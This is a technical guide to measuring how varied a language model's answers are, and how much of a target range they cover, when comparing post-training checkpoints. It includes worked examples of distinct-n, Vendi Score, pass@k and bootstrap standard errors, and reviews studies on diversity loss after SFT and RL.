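Besides temperature, the developer has to set top-p, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The developer can give every model the same temperature and top-p, so that differences in the scores come from the models, or use each model's recommended values, so that the scores describe what its users receive.

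Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout, although the base model's recommended values are 1.0 and 0.7. The base model's diversity, on a measure of differences in meaning, was 11 percent lower at these settings than at the recommended ones. The first SFT stage of the reasoning model lowered the same measure by 62 percent, so the choice of settings cannot explain the fall. A fall of 10 percent would have been much harder to interpret. In a separate paper, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), the same three researchers also drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, but at a temperature of 1.0, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

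For choosing a checkpoint, matched settings are the better default, with a second measurement at the settings planned for release. The win rate and the diversity score should use the same settings, because no user gets both the quality of greedy decoding and the diversity of sampling at temperature 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make the scores less noisy, because this changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the differences between prompts, which makes the scores more uncertain.

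### Length, reasoning traces and chat templates

Longer answers have room for more distinct words and phrases, so a checkpoint can score higher on a word-based measure by writing more. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length does not explain their results. Averaged over their models, answers to a set of school mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions were both about 140 words long, but the answers about misconceptions were twice as diverse in meaning. Because this comparison is between tasks, it does not rule out an effect of length when two checkpoints answer the same prompts.

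*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) controls for length more strictly by comparing only the first 128 or 512 words of each answer and leaving out shorter answers. Two stories that differ only near the end will then count as alike. At a minimum, the developer should report average length beside the diversity score.

Reasoning models write out their working, or trace, before the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the trace before computing any measure, so their scores describe only the final answer. For problems that allow several methods, the trace may contain the variety that matters, so it deserves a separate score. When Karouzos and colleagues instead prevented the final reasoning model from writing a trace, its accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell from 93 to 75 percent, so that version should not stand in for the model people would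 use.

A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around a user's message to show where each turn begins and ends. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, both with the full template and with the bare instruction. Answers were more diverse with the bare instruction in 41 of the 45 model-task pairs. On one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.37 without the template and 0.18 with it. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant also reduced diversity, but less than the full template.

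The chat template matters most in comparisons with a base model, which normally receives plain text. If the post-trained model receives its template, the difference between the two models combines the effects of training and the template. Running the post-trained model with and without the template separates these effects. When two checkpoints use the same template, the developer can keep it for both.

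### What to compare the score with

A drop in diversity relative to the base model reflects all the changes since pretraining, including the removal of any errors. The Olmo 3 base model solved only about a fifth of a set of geometry problems on a single attempt, so much of the variety in its answers came from different mistakes.

Comparing a checkpoint with the previous one isolates the effect of the latest training stage, but can hide diversity lost in earlier stages. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, SFT for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which had lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity in meaning. Afterwards, the model was more diverse than that checkpoint but still 38 percent below the base model. Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed. If each of ten checkpoints loses 5 percent of its predecessor's diversity, the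 last has about 60 percent of the original.

Checking whether a model's answers are less varied than people's requires several human answers to every prompt, whereas a win rate needs only one. Who wrote the human answers also matters, because sixteen answers from different people will usually vary more than sixteen from one person.

When coverage is measured against a stated target, such as a list of genres or viewpoints, a fall shows which of them have gone missing. Prompts on which people disagree need such a target. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect a narrower spread of text but cannot identify which perspectives the model has lost.

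### Standard errors

If a checkpoint wins 68 percent of comparisons on 800 prompts, with one answer per prompt and no ties, the standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 800) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 64.8 to 71.2 percent. Where a tie counts as half a win, as in Sood (2026), *From Scores to Signs*, the developer should divide the standard deviation of the verdicts by √800 instead, because the formula above would give too wide an interval.

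Suppose the judge now compares 16 answers to each prompt, for a total of 12,800 verdicts. Putting 12,800 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which is too small because answers to the same prompt tend to win or lose together. The independent units are the 800 prompts, so Miller recommends averaging the verdicts within each prompt and then computing the standard error from the 800 averages. In his example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one then halves the variance. Sampling more answers can cut it by at most two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more prompts.

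The same mistake is easier to make with diversity scores, because 16 answers to one prompt form 120 pairs, so 500 prompts give 60,000 pairs but still only 500 independent units. Prompts can also depend on one another, for example when several are translations of the same question. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on one multilingual test and three times as large on a reading test.

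When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, the developer should compute the difference in score on each prompt, then the standard error of the mean difference. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 if the developer ignores the pairing. These standard errors don't account for judge errors or for checking the same run repeatedly.

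### A bootstrap over prompts

Miller considers the usual formula for uncertainty sufficient for a plain average of per-prompt scores. A bootstrap is useful for more complex quantities, such as the share of an earlier checkpoint's diversity that remains. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new sets of prompts from the original set. This invented example gives the effective number of different stories for each of five prompts.

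| Prompt | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average diversity score falls from 4.0 to 3.0, so 75 percent remains. The program then draws five prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps both checkpoints' scores for each. If it draws prompts 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1, the average change is −1.3 and the share remaining is 70 percent. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results, which for the average change runs from −1.8 to −0.2. Five prompts are too few for a reliable interval, but the procedure is the same with 500.

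If the prompts are in related groups, the program should draw whole groups. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this with 29 base tasks, keeping all variants of each task together in all 20,000 draws.

Across-prompt diversity needs a different procedure because if the program draws a prompt twice, the same answer appears twice, and the measure would count that as repetition by the model. The developer can avoid this by drawing smaller sets of prompts without repeats and adjusting the interval for their size.

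## Measures of how much a model's answers differ

The diversity score for a set of answers to the same prompt depends on what counts as a difference between two answers. Stories, for example, can differ in wording, meaning or structure, and a measure of one kind of difference can miss the others. All the measures below are for diversity, while pass@k, recall and MAUVE measure coverage.

### Word overlap and compression

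An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest lexical measure, distinct-n, pools the n-grams from all the answers to a prompt:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

It equals 1 when no n-gram repeats and approaches 0 when the answers use the same few over and over. Take three one-line story ideas:

- A: the keeper finds a letter
- B: the keeper finds a map
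- C: a lighthouse attendant discovers some correspondence

A and B together have ten words, six of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.60. A and C together have eleven words, ten of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.91. A and C therefore score as the more diverse pair, although they describe the same event and A and B describe different events.

Distinct-n also falls as answers get longer, because common words such as "the" keep recurring. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, tries to correct for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it as

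EAD-n = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^N])

where U is the number of different n-grams, N is the total number, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power n. EAD normally lies between 0 and 1, though a text with no repeats can score slightly higher.

The correction is small for the samples that a checkpoint comparison uses. Sixteen answers of 200 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, and 3,200 random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce about 3,100 different ones, so EAD-1 is only 3 percent higher than distinct-1. For longer n-grams, V is so large that EAD and distinct-n are almost equal. A checkpoint comparison that uses EAD therefore still needs to control for answer length. The correction matters much more for large pooled samples. With 100,000 tokens, EAD-1 is 2.3 times distinct-1.

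Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score over all pairs of answers. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another. It combines the shares for different values of n by a geometric mean and penalizes texts that are too short. B shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with A, so its BLEU score on single words and word pairs is √(0.8 × 0.75), or 0.77. C shares no word pair with A and scores 0. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means low diversity, although some papers subtract it from 1 so that a high value means high diversity.

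A compression ratio is the size of all the answers joined together, divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. It starts at about 1 and has no fixed maximum, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Longer texts usually compress better, so the samples being compared need to be the same size. Gzip also detects repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it may miss a passage shared by the first and last of sixteen long answers.

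All these measures run in seconds without a language model. They are good at detecting stock phrases, such as an opening sentence shared by sixteen answers, but none can detect a paraphrase.

### Embedding distance and the Vendi Score

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The most common semantic measure is

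mean pairwise distance = average over all pairs of answers of (1 − cosine similarity)

One measure of how much answers differ compares the embeddings of every pair. It is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Sixteen answers require sixteen runs of a small embedding model and 120 comparisons, which takes little compute.

The Vendi Score uses the same similarities but estimates an effective number of dissimilar answers. It is the exponential of an entropy:

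Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities after dividing every entry by the number of answers. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction. Here the eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of variation.

Consider four answers that form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between answers from different pairs. There are six comparisons, two with a distance of 0.2 and four with a distance of 1, so the mean pairwise distance is 4.4 / 6, or about 0.73. For the Vendi Score, dividing the similarities by 4 gives this matrix:

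| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Answer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The pairs do not overlap, so each contributes its own eigenvalues. Giving answers 1 and 2 equal weights, (1, 1), produces 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. Giving them opposite weights, (1, −1), produces 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. Answers 3 and 4 give the same two values. The four eigenvalues are therefore 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and

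entropy = 2 × (0.45 × 0.799 + 0.05 × 2.996) = 1.018

The Vendi Score is the exponential of the entropy, 1.018, which is about 2.77. If the two answers in each pair become identical, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the entropy is ln 2, and the Vendi Score is exactly 2. The mean pairwise distance falls much less, from 0.73 to 0.67.

The last column of the next table adds a set in which all four answers are equally different from one another.

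| Measure | Two similar pairs (0.8) | Two identical pairs | All pairs equally similar (0.267) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Mean distance to the nearest answer | 0.20 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Vendi Score | 2.77 | 2.00 | 3.64 |

Mean pairwise distance cannot distinguish two pairs of near-duplicate answers from four evenly spread answers, while the Vendi Score can. The distance from each answer to its nearest neighbor, which some papers call the Chamfer distance, is even more sensitive to duplicates, but it is 0 for both four identical answers and two pairs of identical answers, even if the pairs have nothing in common.

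Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tried almost the same arrangement on real text. They had language models write four sentences containing a given set of words, then replaced two of the four with paraphrases of the other two. For sentences from GPT-4-turbo, this lowered the average distance to the nearest sentence by 85 percent, the mean pairwise distance by 25 percent, and distinct-4 by only 2 percent.

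The Vendi Score has a setting, q, that changes how much small eigenvalues count. The formula above corresponds to q = 1. In the example with two similar pairs, the score is 3.2 at q = 0.5 and 2.2 when q is infinite, so a paper should report the value of q it used.

The "effective number" depends on how similar the answers' embeddings are, so it can be much lower than the number of distinct ideas. Sixteen stories with different plots can have similar embeddings because they share a setting or style. If the similarity between every two of them is 0.8, their Vendi Score is only 2.7. The choice of embedding model also affects the scores, though it may not much affect comparisons. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of ways to get more varied creative writing from small models, used three embedding models to rank 60 combinations of generating model, dataset and sampling method by diversity.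 The correlations between the three rankings were 0.87 to 0.98.

### Contradiction scores

Two essays on the same policy can have similar embeddings even if one supports the policy and the other opposes it. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier can detect the disagreement by estimating whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple score is the average over pairs, with a contradiction counted as 1, an implication as −1 and anything else as 0, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Karouzos and colleagues use a different scale, on which contradictions outweigh implications when the score is above 1.0.

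The classifier's result depends on the order of the two texts, so comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 240 runs per prompt, or 120,000 for 500 prompts. This is practical with a small classifier, but Karouzos and colleagues used roberta-large-mnli, which accepts at most 512 tokens, too few for a pair of long essays. Contradiction is also the wrong test for fiction, because two stories with different plots rarely contradict each other.

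A high diversity score may come from errors. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Olmo 3 reasoning model from writing out its working, its contradiction score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding distance stayed the same and accuracy fell. They attribute the rise to a variety of wrong answers. On a dataset about contested topics, the reasoning model's answers contradicted one another on balance, and they could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was incoherent.

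### Entropy over clusters or labels

The measures so far give a number without saying what varies. A developer can instead sort the answers into groups and compute how evenly they are spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If eight of sixteen stories take place in a lighthouse, four in a forest and four in a city, the entropy of the setting is 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2¹·⁵ or about 2.8 equally common settings. The minimum is 0, when all the answers fall into one group, and the maximum for sixteen answers is 4 bits.

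Semantic entropy in its original form groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as one answer. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, groups answers with a trained classifier and counts the groups.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measure diversity with labels instead of groups based on pairwise comparisons. They ask models for stories that begin "Once upon a time", and another language model gives each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. They then compute the entropy of each attribute's labels and average the eight values.

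Labels let a developer choose attributes that matter to users and see which ones have become less varied. An average across attributes can hide a problem, since more varied names could offset less varied plots. The labels must be neither too broad nor too narrow. If the labelling model writes "coast" for one lighthouse story and "lighthouse" for another, the same setting counts as two. A fixed list of labels prevents this but requires the developer to know the likely answers in advance. Grouping also ignores differences within a group, so in the earlier example with two pairs, the effective number is 2 whether the members of each pair are similar or identical.

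This method takes more compute than embeddings because a language model has to read all 8,000 answers in a sample of 500 prompts with sixteen answers each. Entropy estimated from sixteen answers is also too low on average when there are many possible labels.

### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use a language model's own predictions to detect repetition. Their method puts the answers one after another and measures how hard each is for a base model to predict after it has processed the earlier ones. If the answers all tell the same story, the later ones become easy to predict. For the answer in position k, the surprise is

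aₖ = −log₂ P(answer k | prompt and answers 1 to k − 1) / length of answer k in bytes

The calculation is repeated for many random orderings, and the average for the last position, aₙ, shows how much remains unpredictable after the base model has processed all the other answers. Random characters would score highest on this alone, since nothing makes them predictable. The method therefore multiplies aₙ by a coherence term:

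score = 2^(−h) · aₙ

where h is the average surprise per byte when the base model has only the prompt and the answer itself. In one test, random characters had an aₙ of 6.68 bits per byte but a coherence of 0.007, so they scored only 0.05. Paraphrases of a single answer scored 0.09, and a set with several different kinds of coherent answer scored 0.19.

The lowest possible score is 0. If earlier answers do not change how predictable later ones are, aₙ equals h and the score is h · 2^(−h), which cannot exceed about 0.53. One weakness is that the score can fall even when answers do not repeat each other. If h falls from 1.2 to 0.8 bits per byte, the score falls from 0.52 to 0.46 because each answer has become easier to predict. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend reporting the whole sequence of aₖ, which lets readers separate this effect from repetition between answers.

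The coherence term does not reliably penalise nonsense. When the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B made the predictions, several kinds of scrambled answer scored 0.29, while several kinds of coherent answer scored 0.19. A mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored highest, at 0.41. Both the number of answers and the predicting model must stay the same across checkpoints. With ten answers and 50 orderings, each prompt takes 60 runs of the base model, and 50 of those runs process all ten answers together.

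Khoriaty and colleagues applied the method to the released stages of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, with a limit of 100 tokens each. For each prompt, they cut all the answers to the same length, and they excluded prompts where this length was under 50 bytes.

| Stage | 150 general prompts | 39 NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
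| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RL | 0.281 | 0.303 |

They had predicted that the score would fall with SFT, fall again with DPO and be lower for the final model than for the base model. All three predictions held on both sets of prompts. They made no prediction about the change from DPO to RL, which was much smaller. The order of the stages was the same when they kept every prompt and did not shorten the answers. The size of the drop from the base model to SFT is less certain because the base model, unlike the later stages, did not use a chat template.

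### How the measures disagree

*One Model, Many Modes* compared three diversity scores based on n-gram overlap, embedding distance and a language model's rating from 1 to 5. Across the 60 combinations, the correlations between these scores were between 0.55 and 0.67. Each score ranked the combinations almost identically on two random halves of the prompts, with correlations of about 0.97, so the lower correlations between scores reflect differences in what they measure rather than noise. The n-gram score was near its maximum for sets of answers that the language model rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, so it could barely distinguish moderately varied sets from very varied ones.

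Rewording a single idea raises lexical scores but leaves semantic scores low. Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set consists almost entirely of paraphrases about an outing with the dog, while the other includes a couple who leave the dog at home. The paraphrases scored higher on the lexical measure based on self-BLEU (0.59 against 0.49) but lower on the Vendi Score computed from embeddings (1.9 against 2.7). The same pattern can appear during training, as in Olmo 3, where EAD rose while embedding distance fell. In the OLMo-2 experiment, where all answers to a prompt had the same length, both measures showed the loss of diversity. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether answer length explains the contrast.

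Incoherent text often scores as diverse. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, distinct-4 rose from 93 to almost 100 percent. The mean pairwise embedding distance rose by only 3 percent, but it was 57 percent higher for grammatical sentences that made no sense than for normal ones. Scrambling text inflates embedding distance less than it inflates word-count measures, but embedding distance still rises when a model changes the subject or writes nonsense. A checkpoint that has started to break down can show rising diversity on every automatic measure, which is one reason to count variety only among good answers.

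### Plot and structure

An embedding reduces a story to one point, so it can miss how the story unfolds. Sixteen stories set in sixteen countries may have distant embeddings even if they all open with the weather and move from loss to reconciliation.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measures two structural patterns in creative writing, the emotional arc of a story and its type of opening. Both lost variety even after post-training designed to preserve diversity. Developers had judged such methods by lexical and embedding-based scores, so a method could appear to work while stories became more alike in structure. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the reward. The results show that a stable embedding score does not rule out a loss of structural variety, but two patterns in one kind of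 writing are not enough to show that this loss always occurs.

Structural measures can also describe variation within a single story. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from four stages of training continue human stories. They converted each sentence to an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. Distances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.71, while three distances of 0.4 give 0. A high value means a story dwells on one subject and then shifts abruptly, and a low value means it moves at an even pace.

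For stories from *The New Yorker*, the human continuations averaged 0.105. The base model's average was 8 percent lower. After SFT, the average was 15 percent lower, and it fell further in later stages. Li and colleagues also found that neutral sentences became more common while sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity became rarer.

These figures show that individual stories became flatter, but not that they became more like one another. Sixteen stories could all have an uneven pace and still share a plot. To measure diversity, a developer has to compare a structural feature across answers, for example by labelling each story's emotional arc and computing the entropy of the labels. Li and colleagues make this kind of comparison for style. They measure how much the stories vary around their average, and this variation also shrank during post-training.

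### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant built the standard early test of diversity measures in 2021. According to Khoriaty and colleagues, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should score the set of originals higher than the set of paraphrases. Each measure is graded by how accurately the best single cutoff on its scores separates the two kinds of set, and guessing would achieve about 50 percent.

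| Measure | Prompt completions | Replies | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 89.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Progressive conditional surprise | 84.6% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Distinct-n | 74.6% | 73.8% | 74.4% |

Sentence embeddings did best on all three tasks. Their lead was larger on a subset where distinct-n was no better than guessing, but Tevet and Berant had selected that subset so that distinct-n would fail. The result for progressive conditional surprise is hard to interpret because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its performance on this benchmark. But workers also seem to have paraphrased their more dramatic endings, which are harder to predict, and this puts a measure based on surprise at a disadvantage. More importantly, telling five different ideas from five versions of one idea is easy, so success at this does not show that a measure can detect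 a 10 percent loss of diversity between two checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve measures on a less extreme range of sentence sets, using GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. The Vendi Score based on embeddings with q = 0.5 agreed with GPT-4o on 73 to 81 percent of pairs, depending on which model wrote the sentences. Self-BLEU on three-word sequences agreed on 48 to 53 percent. Much of this gap came from scrambled or nonsensical sentences. On well-formed sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU reached 74 percent and the Vendi Score 80 percent. On a separate dataset of explanations, both reached 77 percent. Lexical measures are therefore more useful for fluent answers than one would expect from the overall figures.

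Five human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about which set was more diverse 80.6 percent of the time on a sample of 70 pairs. They agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people often disagree about diversity, no automatic measure can match human judgement very closely.

Language models' diversity ratings can depend on the order of the sets and on which model does the rating. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87 percent of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They therefore had it rate each set separately. In *One Model, Many Modes*, five language models rated the same 95 sets of ten answers. Their agreement was 0.39 for diversity, compared with 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One model's diversity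 ratings were 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the others' on the five-point scale. A developer who uses such ratings should therefore keep the same rating model throughout a run.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes human and language-model judgements of diversity as highly correlated, based on 18 prompts. However, the scores it reports for those prompts have a correlation of only about 0.41. People and the language model both rated the paper's own training method as more diverse than the baseline on nearly every prompt, but they did not agree closely on which prompts showed the largest difference.

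In the newest comparison with people, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators and a language model labelled stories for genre, style and tone, as well as for aspects of quality such as completeness. The language model matched the combined human labels 89.9 percent of the time, and the annotators matched one another 91.6 percent of the time. These averages include the quality labels, on which people agreed much more often. For genre, style and tone, the language model agreed with the combined human label slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another. This supports using a language model to label stories, but the labels remain partly a matter of taste. Correct labels for individual stories also don't guarantee that the entropy calculated from them matches a reader's sense of variety.

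### Choosing measures for each kind of prompt

Lexical, semantic and structural measures capture different things, so a developer should use two or three together and choose them before the run. Embedding distance is the best general-purpose option because it agrees most closely with human judgement and takes little compute. It should be paired with another measure that detects what it misses, chosen to suit the kind of prompt.

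When a question has one right answer, counting different final answers is more informative than comparing embeddings. For programs, Karouzos and colleagues compare syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and omit superficial details such as spacing. On questions where people disagree, the position an answer takes matters more than its wording or topic.

| Prompt class | Measures | Main caution |
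|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Entropy over final answers; entropy over solution methods, or syntax-tree distance for code | Lower entropy over final answers is usually an improvement |
| Many good answers | Mean pairwise embedding distance; entropy over labels for plot, opening and emotional arc; self-BLEU for stock phrases | Nonsense can raise the scores |
| People disagree | Entropy over the positions taken; contradiction score | Contradictions may be errors, and neither measure shows which views are missing |

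## Measures of how much of a target range the answers cover

Diversity measures compare a model's answers only with one another, so they cannot show that an answer is missing. Suppose a user asks why a car won't start. Sixteen answers that name the starter motor, the fuel pump, a blown fuse and other parts would have a high average embedding distance and a high Vendi Score, even if none of them mentioned a flat battery. To notice the gap, a developer needs to compare the answers with a reference, such as a list of common causes or answers from mechanics.

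Researchers use the word "coverage" for four comparisons of this kind.

| What the model covers | Target | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | A set of problems with checkable answers | Pass@k |
| Human answers | A sample of what people write | Recall, MAUVE |
| Viewpoints | A list of reasonable positions on a question | Share of the list expressed |
| Good answers in theory | All high-quality answers to a prompt | The probability the model gives them |

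A checkpoint can gain coverage of one target while losing coverage of another. For example, it may solve more mathematics problems in sixteen tries but express fewer political positions than before. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer names the target.

### Pass@k

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, a developer could draw exactly k answers to each problem and record whether any is right, but the result for each problem would then be either 0 or 1, which makes the average noisy. A better method is to draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

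pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain only wrong ones. With 16 answers, of which 2 are correct, and k = 4, there are 1,820 possible sets and 1,001 of them contain no correct answer. The estimate is therefore 45 percent. The developer then averages the estimates over all problems.

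This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Putting the observed success rate, 2/16, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 41 percent here, but estimates made this way are too low on average.

The ranking of two checkpoints can reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, checkpoint A might succeed in nine of ten attempts on 60 percent of problems and never solve the rest, while checkpoint B succeeds in three of ten attempts on every problem.

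| k | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 99.7% |

Checkpoint A is better for a user who reads one answer and cannot check it. Checkpoint B is better if a program can test each answer and try again, or if the checkpoint will go on to RL, which can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces. A developer should therefore choose k based on how many attempts the model will get in use or in the next training stage. This can require little extra sampling. The Olmo 3 suite, for example, already samples 32 answers per AIME problem, which is enough to estimate pass@16.

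Lucky guesses limit how large k can usefully be in pass@k. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99 percent. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would still have a pass@1024 of about 64 percent. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

### Does RL shrink the range of solvable problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RL training on problems with checkable answers. The starting models were base models, except for code and images, where they had already had some post-training. The team sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva,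 a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

They also tracked one training run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on the 500 problems in MATH500.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
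|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

A developer choosing a checkpoint by pass@1 would pick step 450 on either test. On the competition problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Each pass@256 figure on those problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small drop by step 150 could be chance, but the total drop of 5.2 points probably is not. MATH500 shows little because the base model already solves nearly all of it in 256 tries. In a comparison that used the step 150 result for GRPO, three of six RL algorithms matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the competition problems.

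Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a range of LiveCodeBench coding problems, the RL-trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. To rule out guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In school mathematics, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly and had at least one valid solution for 24, while the RL-trained model had valid solutions for 23 of 25. Raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's did not close the gap, and adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower. Training on the output of a stronger model,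 by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

In the fullest reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this shows. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already indistinguishable from 100 percent. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it further concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often. Most RL updates usually come from such problems, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some problems for the first time.

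One study tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts through further training. Some became solvable, mostly early in the run, but a larger number of problems that had been solvable no longer were. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests.

Part of the disagreement is about what "unsolvable" means. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 256 attempts in a row 77 percent of the time. If RL raises its success rate to one in a hundred, the model will succeed at least once in 256 attempts 92 percent of the time. That is a real gain for anyone who can run 256 attempts, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Chen and colleagues examine sampling noise in an appendix, but no finite number of failures can show that a model's chance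 of success was zero.

Both groups found that long training raises pass@1 only slightly while increasingly reducing coverage. In the run by Chen and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, averaged over two hard test sets, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping early sometimes lowers pass@1 by more. With a variant of RL that gives less weight to rewarding correct answers, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 by 3.7 points on one of these sets and 1.5 on the other, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 and 2.9 points. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

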